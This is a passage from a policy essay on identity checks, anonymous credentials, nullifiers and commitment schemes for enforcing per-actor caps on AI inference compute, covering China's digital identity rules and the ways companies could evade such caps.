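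The forty million people enrolled are less than 4 per cent of China's more than one billion internet users, and they average seven checks each. The service itself therefore gives the state little record of most people's online activity so far. But its use is growing. The bureau counts 25 laws, regulations and policy documents that refer to it, and the connected services include banks, hospitals and parcel delivery.

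Keeping identity documents away from platforms can protect people if a platform is hacked. China Media Project, which studies the Chinese media, notes that hackers extracted the details of more than 500 million people through the social network Weibo in 2020. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argued, however, that the new service could do little to protect people because they had already given their details to hundreds of sites and apps. A central database would also attract hackers, and China Media Project cites the 2022 hack of Shanghai's police database.

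Lao's main objection was that "the real purpose is to control people's behavior on the Internet," as she wrote in a post that has since disappeared. China Media Project warns that the authorities might one day bar someone from the internet by blocking a single number. A regulator enforcing a limit on each actor would want a similar power, which could also be used to silence critics. A law professor at Peking University expected the service to encourage self-censorship, which could happen even if the authorities never blocked anyone.

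Caixin Global's *New Rules Issued for Online Identity Verification* (2025) reports that the draft rules drew more than 17,000 suggestions, many about keeping the service voluntary, and that the final version stresses this principle. Critics still doubt that the service will stay voluntary. Even without a legal obligation, a service can become hard to avoid if enough banks, employers and websites expect people to use it.

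### Identities for companies and agents

The 2025 Measures cover only natural persons. In November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and ten other bodies issued rules on a "distributed digital identity" that also covers companies, public institutions and industrial equipment. The rules take effect on 1 March 2027. China Net's *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026) reproduces the text. People can prove who they are through the network identity service, and companies can use their registration codes. Foreign companies can submit identity documents from a notary or law firm in their home country.

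The rules encourage the use of these identities for AI agents. They also let users issue credentials that authorise someone else to use their data or handle business for them. South and colleagues' delegation tokens do something similar, but under these rules the state would have verified the person or company at the start of the chain of delegation.

An operator authorised by the Cyberspace Administration will run the underlying blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, even though the system is called "distributed". In *China: New Digital ID Rules Deepen State Control Over Identity Online*, Chinese Human Rights Defenders (2026) object that the identifiers are permanent and that the rules create no independent oversight. The rules also encourage links with tax, transport, customs and digital currency, which could make it easier to connect a person's finances and movements with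 their online activity. Use of the new identity is officially voluntary too.

Biometric Update's *China seeks feedback on state-backed decentralized digital identity framework* noted that China's draft framework used selective disclosure, which lets a user reveal one fact, such as her age, without the rest of her record. This limits what each service learns, but a permanent identifier still lets different services recognise the same user. To prevent that, a credential has to be unlinkable, meaning that nobody can connect one use of it with another.

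### Signing a token without seeing it

In 1982, David Chaum proposed the blind signature as a way to do this. The issuer of a credential signs a token without seeing it, as if signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper. The following example uses small numbers and arithmetic modulo 33, so only the remainder after division by 33 counts.

1. The issuer publishes the exponent 3 and keeps the exponent 7 secret. Raising a number to one power and then the other gives back the original number.
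2. The user chooses the token 5 and a random blinding factor, 2. She multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that she is entitled to a token, raises 7 to its secret power and returns the result, 28.
4. The user divides 28 by her blinding factor and gets 14, which is the issuer's signature on 5.

Anyone can check the signature with the public exponent, since 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. When the user later spends the token, the issuer sees 5 and 14, but its records contain only 7 and 28. It cannot link the two pairs, because the token 10 with the blinding factor 16 would also have produced 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the secret exponent.

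Privacy Pass applies this idea to websites. The IETF published it in 2024 as RFCs 9576, 9577 and 9578, which describe the architecture, how a website requests a token, and how an issuer creates one. An attester checks something about the user, such as whether she has an account or a genuine device. An issuer then signs her token without seeing it, and the website accepts the token if the signature is valid. The website must record which tokens have been used, because anyone can copy a token and try to use it again.

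If the attester lets each customer have 100 tokens a day, the customer can make at most 100 requests a day, and the website doesn't learn which requests were hers. But the attester and the website can identify her by comparing their records if, for example, only one person obtained a token in a given hour and someone used one a minute later. A dishonest issuer could also identify users by signing each user's tokens with a different key, so users need a way to confirm that everyone sees the same one.

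### One credential for each person

Privacy Pass does not specify what the attester checks. If it checks email accounts, someone with 20 accounts gets 20 allowances. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a credential that lets a user show she is a real person, not an AI, without revealing which person. The issuer gives each person at most one credential. The user has a different pseudonym at each service, and the services cannot link the pseudonyms, even with the issuer's help.

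A service that accepts anonymous credentials can still recognise a returning user, so it can hold her to one allowance or ban her. The issuer can check that an applicant is a person by requiring something software cannot do, such as attending an appointment with an identity document. The issuer may therefore know who received a credential, but not where she uses it. China's network identity service already checks documents and could in principle issue such credentials. The state would then confirm each person's identity once and take no part in later logins.

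Adler and colleagues would allow a range of issuers, including governments and private institutions. Having several issuers would prevent any one of them from deciding who may take part in online life. But if three issuers did not compare their lists, one person could obtain three credentials and three allowances. Users can also lend or sell their credentials. A fraudster who pays 200 students for theirs has 200 genuine credentials, each correctly issued to a real person.

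### How a nullifier exposes overuse

A rate-limiting nullifier lets a user make her own tokens after registering once. With each request she sends a zero-knowledge proof that she is on the list of registered users, without showing which entry is hers. The scheme reveals her secret only if she exceeds the rate limit.

Suppose the limit is one request per period, and all arithmetic is modulo 97. The user's secret is 17. From the secret and the date, her software calculates a slope for this period, 5. Together they define the line

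y = 17 + 5x.

Every request must include one point on this line. The software derives x from the text of the request. If x is 3 for her request, then y is 32 and the provider receives the point (3, 32). The point doesn't reveal the secret, because there is a line through it for every possible secret. For example, a secret of 2 with a slope of 10 fits, and so does a secret of 20 with a slope of 4.

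If she sends another request in the same period and its x is 8, she has to reveal the point (8, 57). Two points determine a line, so the provider can now calculate

slope = (57 − 32) ÷ (8 − 3) = 5

secret = 32 − 5 × 3 = 17.

In the next period the slope changes, say to 40. A request with an x of 8 then gives a y of 46, which is the remainder when 17 + 320 = 337 is divided by 97. A provider that combined this point with (3, 32) from the earlier period would calculate a secret of 43 instead of 17, so combining requests from different periods does not reveal the secret.

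The provider also needs to know which points are on the same line. Each request therefore includes a nullifier, a short string calculated from the line's slope, which is the same for every request on that line. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the user calculated the point and the nullifier correctly from a registered secret, so she can't make them up.

To raise the limit to 20,000 requests a day, the system can make the slope depend on both the date and a slot number from 1 to 20,000. The user proves that her slot number is in this range without revealing the number. If she sends 20,001 requests, at least two must use the same slot, which exposes her secret. *Rate-Limiting Nullifiers for Gasless Sequencer Admission in Ethereum Layer-2 Rollups* (Şen, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) proposes nullifiers to control spam on blockchain networks without relying on transaction fees.

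The list of registered users contains a hash of each user's secret. Anyone who learns a secret, say 17, can hash it to find the matching entry and have that entry cancelled. They can link the entry to a name only if the registrar recorded one.

### Paying for AI without an account

*ZK API Usage Credits*, a 2026 proposal by Crapis and Buterin, applies nullifiers to paid requests to AI models. A user deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and pays out funds by fixed rules. She can then send requests without an account, and the provider cannot tell which depositor sent them or whether two came from the same person.

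Crapis and Buterin tie the slope to a numbered ticket instead of a period of time. A user who spends the same ticket on two different requests reveals her secret, and whoever notices can claim her deposit. Tickets are numbered from zero, and she may use ticket *i* only if she can prove that

(*i* + 1) × *C* ≤ *D* + *R*,

where *C* is the maximum price of a request, *D* is her deposit and *R* is the total of her refunds. The refunds are necessary because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. If she deposits $100 and the maximum is $1, she starts with 100 tickets. If each answer costs only 20 cents, the provider refunds 80 cents each time, and she can make 496 requests before the remaining 80 cents no longer cover the maximum.

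The scheme limits a user's spending but doesn't cap an actor's total use, so a company that wants ten times as many answers can deposit ten times as much. A regulator could adapt the method by tying the slope to a date and a slot number, as in the earlier example, but would still have to stop an actor from registering 20 secrets. One commenter on the proposal suggests making spammers lock up a deposit for every account. This would make a Sybil attack expensive, but the actors with the most money, such as states and large companies, could best afford it.

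Once a user's secret is public, the provider can use it to recalculate the nullifiers of all her earlier tickets and so identify every request she has sent under that secret. If a software fault spent one ticket twice, an honest user would therefore lose her privacy as well as her deposit.

Even without a fault, the provider may be able to link requests. In a reply to *ZK API Usage Credits*, a former Hugging Face machine-learning engineer points out that the provider can see how long each answer is and how long it takes to produce. With enough requests, software could use these patterns to group requests by user. He suggests selling answers in a few fixed sizes, so that many requests look alike, and estimates that unused tokens would add 20 to 40 per cent to the cost. Another reply notes that the deposit is public, so a cryptocurrency exchange that has checked the depositor's identity can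 see that she uses the service.

The content of the requests is harder to disguise. A user who pastes her CV into a chatbot identifies herself, even if her credential is anonymous. Even without a CV, a long conversation may reveal who she is through her job, her town or her writing style. One commenter concluded that the problem was unsolvable, while another answered that anonymous payment is useful even if the content is not anonymous. The second view is more convincing, because an accidental clue in one conversation does less damage if the provider cannot link that conversation to the user's others.

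### Why companies are harder to count than people

All these methods cap use per credential, so they cap use per actor only if someone ensures that each actor has one credential. This is difficult but possible for people, since a person has one body and one date of birth, and a state with good registers can usually notice a second application. Dual nationals and people without documents are exceptions that an issuer can handle individually.

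A firm that wants 20 credentials can set up 20 subsidiaries, each with genuine documents, so stricter checks would not help. China's new identity rules distinguish between registered organisations, which a state authority verifies by their codes, and branches without codes, which the parent organisation verifies. A subsidiary has its own code and would count as a separate organisation. The rules correctly establish which organisation is acting, as intended, but they aren't meant to group companies by owner.

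An issuer could give one credential to each corporate group, but it would first have to define a group. If two companies each own half of a joint venture, the venture's compute use could count against either of them, both or neither. Investors could also stay just below any ownership threshold, as they can with the test for beneficial owners. When one firm buys another, the issuer has to withdraw one of their credentials, but it may not know which one if it issued them anonymously.

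A firm with 1,000 employees could obtain 1,000 allowances by asking them all to use their personal credentials at work. A rule would have to state whether such requests count against the employee's allowance or the employer's, and the provider could not tell from an anonymous credential which one applied.

Anonymous credentials also protect large companies less than individuals. A credential hides its holder among everyone who has the same kind, which might be two million people for an ordinary credential but only three companies for one that grants a very large allowance. With three companies, the provider can guess the right one a third of the time, and the subject of a request will often reveal which company sent it. Large companies also have a weaker claim to anonymity, because their use can affect many people and they usually negotiate contracts under their own names. A regulator could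 therefore require named credentials for companies and allow anonymous ones for individuals below a modest limit. Fraudsters would then try to pass as individuals, as they already do by opening thousands of false accounts.

### Tracing misuse afterwards

Unlinkable use protects people from providers that profile them. A participant in the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal describes someone who asks an AI about a local restaurant and, in another conversation, how to overthrow the Iranian government. A provider that can link the two conversations knows roughly where a dissident lives. Real-name registration is worse for the dissident, since a government may be able to demand her name.

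The same protection helps someone trying to misuse a model. A provider that sees 100 attempts to bypass its safeguards cannot tell whether one persistent attacker or 100 curious people made them, and banning the sender of one request may not stop that person from sending another. The provider would still notice if thousands of requests used the same prompt. But Anthropic linked accounts partly through shared payment methods and identified companies partly through metadata, and an anonymous system is designed to remove this kind of evidence.

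Crapis and Buterin address this with a second deposit, which the provider can destroy but not keep if a request breaks its rules. The provider therefore gains nothing by making false accusations. Each case appears on a public record without the user's name, so outsiders can see how often the provider uses this power. The risk of losing the deposit may deter casual misuse, but someone planning a serious crime could accept that loss, and the police would have no name to investigate.

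Some designs hide the user's identity but let certain people uncover it under stated conditions. An early example is the group signature, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. Any member of a group can sign anonymously, but a manager can find out who signed. In a version for AI requests, the user would encrypt her registered identity, attach it to the request, and prove in zero knowledge that she had encrypted the right one. The provider could not read it. A court, a data-protection authority and other trustees would each hold part of the key, and a minimum number of them would have to agree before the identity could be decrypted.

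| Design | What the provider sees | Who can trace a request to a name |
|---|---|---|
| Real-name registration with the platform | A named person and everything she does on the account | The platform, and any authority that obtains its records |
| China's network identity service | An account whose owner has passed a check | The state, with help from the platform's logs |
| Blind-signed token | A valid token | Nobody, from the token alone |
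| Personhood credential | A pseudonym that returns to the same service | Nobody, from the pseudonym alone |
| Rate-limiting nullifier | A valid request within the limit | Nobody while the user keeps to the limit; afterwards the registrar, if it recorded names |
| Encrypted identity with trustees | A valid request and an unreadable identity | The trustees, if enough of them agree |

Nullifiers also reveal information under a stated condition, but a calculation shows whether the user has met it. Identifying misuse requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether a request about software weaknesses was part of an attack or an assignment. The trustees may have to decide this before they know whether the requester had permission.

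Dividing the key reduces the danger that one trustee will abuse it. If any three of five trustees can uncover an identity, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving in to an improper demand, the chance that three or more give in is about 0.9 per cent. But trustees in one country may not be independent, because a government can put pressure on all of them at once. A later law could also change the conditions for uncovering identities. A system that a legislature created for biological weapons cases could then be used for copyright claims, and the encrypted identities from earlier years would still be in the logs.

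Critics of such designs also object that the ability to uncover identities is dangerous even if nobody uses it. Thieves who stole enough parts of the key could identify the sender of every stored request, and people who know this may avoid sensitive but lawful questions. Deleting the encrypted identities after a few weeks would limit the damage, but it would also protect anyone whose misuse came to light later, such as an attacker who waits months before exploiting a software flaw that a model helped find.

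How much of this risk is justified depends on the rule being enforced. A provider can use nullifiers to enforce a cap without knowing anyone's name, and users can prove a qualification without giving their names. Only punishment requires a name, which is a reason to use trustees only for the few models whose misuse could do great harm, and not for ordinary chatbots.

Uncovering an identity leads investigators only to the person who registered the credential. If that person sold it to a stranger, investigators would still have to find the stranger. If a state registered its officers under invented names, the trustees would decrypt only an invented name.

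## What a limit on each actor's inference would require

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative includes a cap on each actor's test-time compute among its sample rules but does not say how anyone would enforce it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them set thresholds, but these apply to the compute used for initial or further training, or to the hardware's processing speed, and not to how much inference an actor may use.

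The design below combines published parts with new ones, and nobody has tested the combination. Any rule or number without a named source is invented for illustration.

### Whom to count

The regulator first has to decide who counts as one actor.

| Unit | What it suits | How an actor could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Misuse that one person could carry out alone | A company uses its employees' allowances |
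| Company | Firms with a simple structure | The owner sets up subsidiaries |
| Corporate group | Large developers and their affiliates | The group hides its ownership of a company |
| State | Agreements about national totals | A government gives its army most of the national allowance, which breaks no rule |

For organisations, the limit is best applied to the corporate group. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, similarly argues that regulation of frontier AI should address the risks from a developer's activities as a whole. A group cap depends on identifying the beneficial owners. Counting a company's use towards its owners' caps in proportion to their stakes would remove their incentive to keep those stakes just below a threshold. If two groups each own half of a joint venture that uses 40 units, 20 units count towards each group's cap, and if an investor owns 24 per cent of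 a company, 24 per cent of the company's use counts towards the investor's cap. But a pension fund with small stakes in hundreds of companies might soon exceed its cap, so the regulator would have to exempt passive investors and check that they were passive.

Inference by AI agents should count against the limit of the actor that delegated the task, however many agents take part. It is harder to decide whose limit should apply when a company builds a product on another company's model. A seller of legal software might send a million requests a day on behalf of thousands of lawyers. One solution is to count each request against the seller's limit unless the seller attaches a customer's registered identifier. This would give sellers a reason to identify their customers, but also a reason to invent fake ones.

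The limit must also count developers' own use. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape oversight by classifying its use as internal or by failing to identify itself as a customer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects frontier companies to track their compute meticulously, but considers sorting it by purpose the main difficulty. Other proposed limits on AI companies have the same problem, such as a rule discussed in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that would reserve minimum shares of a company's compute for customers and for safety research. A developer close to its inference cap would be tempted to record its own research as customer traffic.

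### What to count

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that there is no universally agreed way to measure a model's compute for regulation. Counting tokens alone would favour users of large models, which need more computation per token. Providers already record most of the data a better measure would need. According to Ansari, their usage records separate reasoning from answers, and also separate newly processed text from text stored during an earlier request.

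A simple charge would be two operations per active parameter for each fresh token, the rule of thumb used earlier. On a model with 100 billion active parameters, the 39,200 tokens in the log entry would use about 7.8 × 10¹⁵ operations. If one unit is 10¹⁸ operations and the cap is 100 units a day, an actor could make about 12,800 such exchanges daily. A company would not have to publish the size of a secret model, because the Verifier could inspect the model once and agree a charge per token for that fingerprint.

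The regulator would need to revise the cap regularly. Ansari warns that high-capability inference will take less and less compute, so actors will be able to get round a limit based on today's models. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability on the hardest benchmarks falls by about a factor of three a year. If inference followed the same trend, the regulator would have to lower a cap of 100 units to about 11 within two years to keep it equally strict.

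The provider's count may also be false. Many services hide the model's reasoning, and *CoIn* (2025) found that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by at least ten to one. Its method detected inflated counts in 94.7 per cent of tests. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead estimates the hidden count from the prompt and answer, because cryptographic signatures offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole process.

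Both methods are meant to protect customers from overcharging. But a provider that wanted to help a customer exceed a cap would report too few tokens, and the customer would not complain. Proofs of whole replies, such as Sable's, are more useful here because a provider could not under-report tokens without contradicting the proof, as long as the proof covered the reasoning as well as the answer.

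### Who issues identities and keeps the register

The European Union faces a similar problem with the digital euro, a planned electronic currency that banks and other payment companies would distribute. Each user could hold only a limited amount, so someone would have to check each user's holdings across companies. The EU's data-protection supervisor writes that the 2023 proposal would let the European Central Bank and national central banks set up a single access point for these checks (EDPS, 2023). Under the definitions in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)369*, central banks would see an identifier that they could not link to a person, and each user would have a separate alias that only the user or the payment company could link to a name. The law was still under negotiation in August 2026, when the industry association DIGITALEUROPE published its recommendations in *From vision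 to value* (2026).

A cap on inference could divide knowledge in a similar way. An issuer would check documents and give each actor one identifier, so it would know actors' names but not their usage. Each provider would know its own customers and their usage. A separate register would total the usage under each identifier without holding names.

The limit would also require someone to correct the records. Agence Europe's *ECB examining different options for users holding several digital euro accounts* says that a user who changed their surname might be able to open another wallet and get a second holding limit if some payment companies did not find out, at least until the identity checks were complete. A company that merged or changed its name could gain a second inference allowance in the same way. Only the issuer should therefore be able to change which actor an identifier belongs to, and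 it should have to inform every provider. Providers could correct usage figures by adding a visible amendment, but not by deleting the original. Actors should be able to see their own entries and appeal to an independent body, since the victim of a stolen key may be the first to notice unexpected use.

A central register would also create privacy risks. According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on digital euro*, data-protection authorities advised the EU to assess whether the digital euro's single access point was necessary and proportionate, and said that decentralised storage of identifiers was feasible. The concern may be stronger for AI, since monitoring queries is, in Ansari's view, legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. The register would hold amounts of inference, not prompts, but a sudden rise in a company's use might still reveal that it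 was working on something new.

### Linking transcripts to actors

The register's totals need evidence, so each inference transcript should include a field for the actor. If that field contained the identifier itself, a Verifier could follow a company from one transcript to the next. The login software should instead combine the identifier with a fresh random number and record a hash of the two. Two requests from the same actor would then produce unrelated strings. Without the random number, anyone with a list of the identifiers could hash each one and look for a match.

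This software has to run on attested hardware, or the provider could falsify the records. The actor could also sign each request with its own key, so that a provider could not count someone else's use against the actor's limit.

The Verifier then has to check totals without seeing the amount in each transcript. The Pedersen commitment, a standard cryptographic tool, makes this possible. In the following example, all arithmetic is modulo 23.

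1. An actor makes a request that costs 2 units. The provider chooses the random number 5 and publishes 2² × 3⁵ = 972, which leaves 6.
2. The same actor makes a request that costs 3 units. The provider chooses the random number 3 and publishes 2³ × 3³ = 216, which leaves 9.
3. At the end of the day, the provider reports a total of 5 units and the sum of its random numbers, 8.
4. The Verifier multiplies the two commitments to get 54, which leaves 8. It then calculates 2⁵ × 3⁸ = 209,952, which also leaves 8, so the total is correct.

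Real systems use much larger numbers, so that nobody can work out the individual amounts or find a false total that fits. The provider must also prove that no amount is negative, because it could otherwise cancel out 40 units with an entry of −40. To show which commitments belong together, the register could give each actor a new label every day. The Verifier would learn that the actor with a given label had used 60 units, but not who the actor was or which label it had the day before.

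*TensorCommitments* (2026) supports part of this design. Its method lets anyone check a combined commitment without seeing the individual contributions, though the paper applies it to computers training a model together, not to usage records. It reports an overhead of less than 1 per cent for the Prover and about 0.1 per cent for the Verifier. Committing to a single number should add even less overhead, so every exchange could include a commitment.

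Full proofs would be necessary only for a sample of requests, to confirm that the recorded amounts match the computation. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how *IMMACULATE* produces proofs for sampled requests and links the rest in a hash chain, in which each record includes a hash of the one before. *NanoZK* proofs can hide the user's input from the Verifier and any outside auditor, although each proof takes minutes.

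### Adding up use across providers

Suppose an actor limited to 100 units uses 60 at one provider and 50 at another. Each provider sees a customer within the limit, but the total is 110. Anthropic already applies a single rate limit to a customer's use of its US and global services, according to Ansari, but it cannot see what the same customer uses at OpenAI.

The two providers could report their figures to the register. To keep the figures secret, they could agree on a random number *r*, and one could report 60 + *r* and the other 50 − *r*, with all arithmetic modulo 1,000. If *r* is 700, the reports are 760 and 350. They add up to 1,110, which is 110 modulo 1,000, so the register would show the breach. Neither report reveals anything by itself, because a random *r* makes every number from 0 to 999 equally likely.

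The register must not reveal the total. If the first provider learned that the total was 110, it could subtract its own 60 and work out the other's figure. A better version would reveal only whether the total exceeded 100. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result from secret inputs, could do this. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* cites a system that uses this technique to run a seven-billion-parameter model at about 22 seconds per token. Checking whether one sum exceeds 100 takes far less computation, so the computing required should not be an obstacle.

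The providers also need a new *r* for every actor and every period. If they used the same one twice, the register could subtract one report from the other to find how much the actor's use had changed. With more than two providers, each pair would share a random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Fifty providers form 1,225 pairs. If one provider failed to report, the random numbers it shared with the others would not cancel, and the total would be useless.

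Random numbers hide the figures but do not prevent misreporting, since the first provider could falsely report 40 + *r*. To detect this, the register could multiply both providers' commitments for the actor and check the product against the reported total. The providers would have to combine the random numbers from their commitments, masking them in the same way.

This works only if both providers use the same identifier for the actor. If one provider lists the actor as company 8812 and the other as company 3307, the register records two actors with 60 and 50 units, both within the cap. However, a shared identifier would let the providers compare their customer lists. The register could prevent this by giving each provider a different label for the actor and keeping the list that matches them, but it would then hold a record of which providers each actor used.

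| Method | What the register learns | When it can stop the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Open reports | Use at each provider | After the next report |
| Masked reports | The total | After the next report |
| Allowance divided in advance | How much the actor may use at each provider | Before the actor exceeds the cap |
| Anonymous credential with 100 numbered slots, using nullifiers | Which slots somebody has used, but not who | When the actor reuses a slot |

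Timing matters because a provider cannot take back an answer it has already given. If providers reported once a day and each enforced only its own limit of 100 units, an actor with accounts at ten providers could use 1,000 units before the excess appeared in the register. Dividing the allowance among providers in advance prevents this, because once the register has assigned 60 units to the first provider, only 40 remain for the second. This is the simplest method and probably the best for large companies, but numbered slots would protect individuals better.

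### Who has to catch each failure

| Failure | Example | Model-level verification | Identity checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlogged inference | A provider runs 50 attempts at a problem and records one | Must catch it | Cannot help |
| Invented users | A provider divides 110 units between two fictitious companies | Cannot help | Must catch it |
| Borrowed identities | A company at its limit uses another's allowance | Cannot help | Must catch it, with help from the provider's monitoring |
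| Compute outside the regime | An actor runs a model on undeclared chips | Cannot help | Cannot help |

A hash chain shows whether someone has removed a record, but not whether an exchange was never recorded. Comparing the records with the chips' total activity would expose only large gaps. If a provider supplies a million units a day, ten hidden units are 0.001 per cent of the total, far too few to distinguish from normal changes in demand. The cap therefore depends on the complete hardware record described earlier, which would have to include attempts that the model discards.

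Detecting invented users requires an outside audit of the people behind the identifiers. If every identifier needs the issuer's signature, a provider cannot invent customers alone, but a state that controls both the provider and the issuer still can. Auditors are more likely to find invented users if they concentrate on heavy users. Under a cap of 100 units a day, an actor that wants 10,000 needs at least 100 invented identities, each used up to the cap. In a register of a million identifiers, a random sample of 60 would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of including one of them. But if only 2,000 identifiers use more than 90 units, the invented ones make up 5 per cent of that group, and a sample of 60 from it has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

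The actor could avoid this group by spreading its use over 1,000 identities at ten units each, but it would then have to invent ten times as many. The issuer would need to reveal only the sampled names to the auditor. The auditor would have to confirm that those customers exist, using evidence the provider does not control, such as tax records or a visit.

*IMMACULATE* suggests another test. Its auditor poses as an ordinary user, receives an answer, then reveals itself and demands a proof. An auditor with a registered identifier could similarly buy ten units from each provider and check whether the purchases appeared in the register. This would catch a provider that under-reports everyone's use, but not one that under-reports only a favoured customer's use.

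Borrowed identities are harder to detect, because the documents, the identifier and the computation are all genuine. Besides using stolen credentials, an actor could buy spare allowances from willing sellers. If a million actors could each use 100 units a day but used five on average, 95 million units would be available to borrow. A default allowance of ten units, and larger ones on application, would reduce this to five million. Providers might also notice that two supposedly unrelated customers send the same prompts. A Verifier that sees only totals could not, so the design's privacy makes borrowing harder to detect.

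Compute outside the regime sets a practical lower limit on the cap. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100-class chip can supply about 35 units a day, so three privately owned chips would match the 100-unit allowance. Ansari also points to networks that split a request among many computers in different places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that restricting inference on chips may be feasible, though very difficult, if inference still requires a lot of hardware, such as more than 64 cutting-edge chips.

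Sixty-four H100-class chips would supply about 2,200 units a day. A cap at that level would be easier to defend than one of 100, because an actor would need a substantial cluster of its own to get round it. At $5 per chip-hour, that much computation costs about $2.8 million a year. Few actors would therefore come near the cap, and the issuer could investigate each of them closely.

A limit on how many chips an actor owns is easier to verify than a limit on how much it uses them. Baker and colleagues explain that, to check ownership, the Verifier would need only declarations and a search for large, undeclared clusters. The regulator could connect the two limits by counting owners' chips as if they ran all day, which comes to about 276 units for an eight-chip server. This would be unfair to owners whose chips are often idle, but they could install the recording hardware and have only their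 actual use counted.
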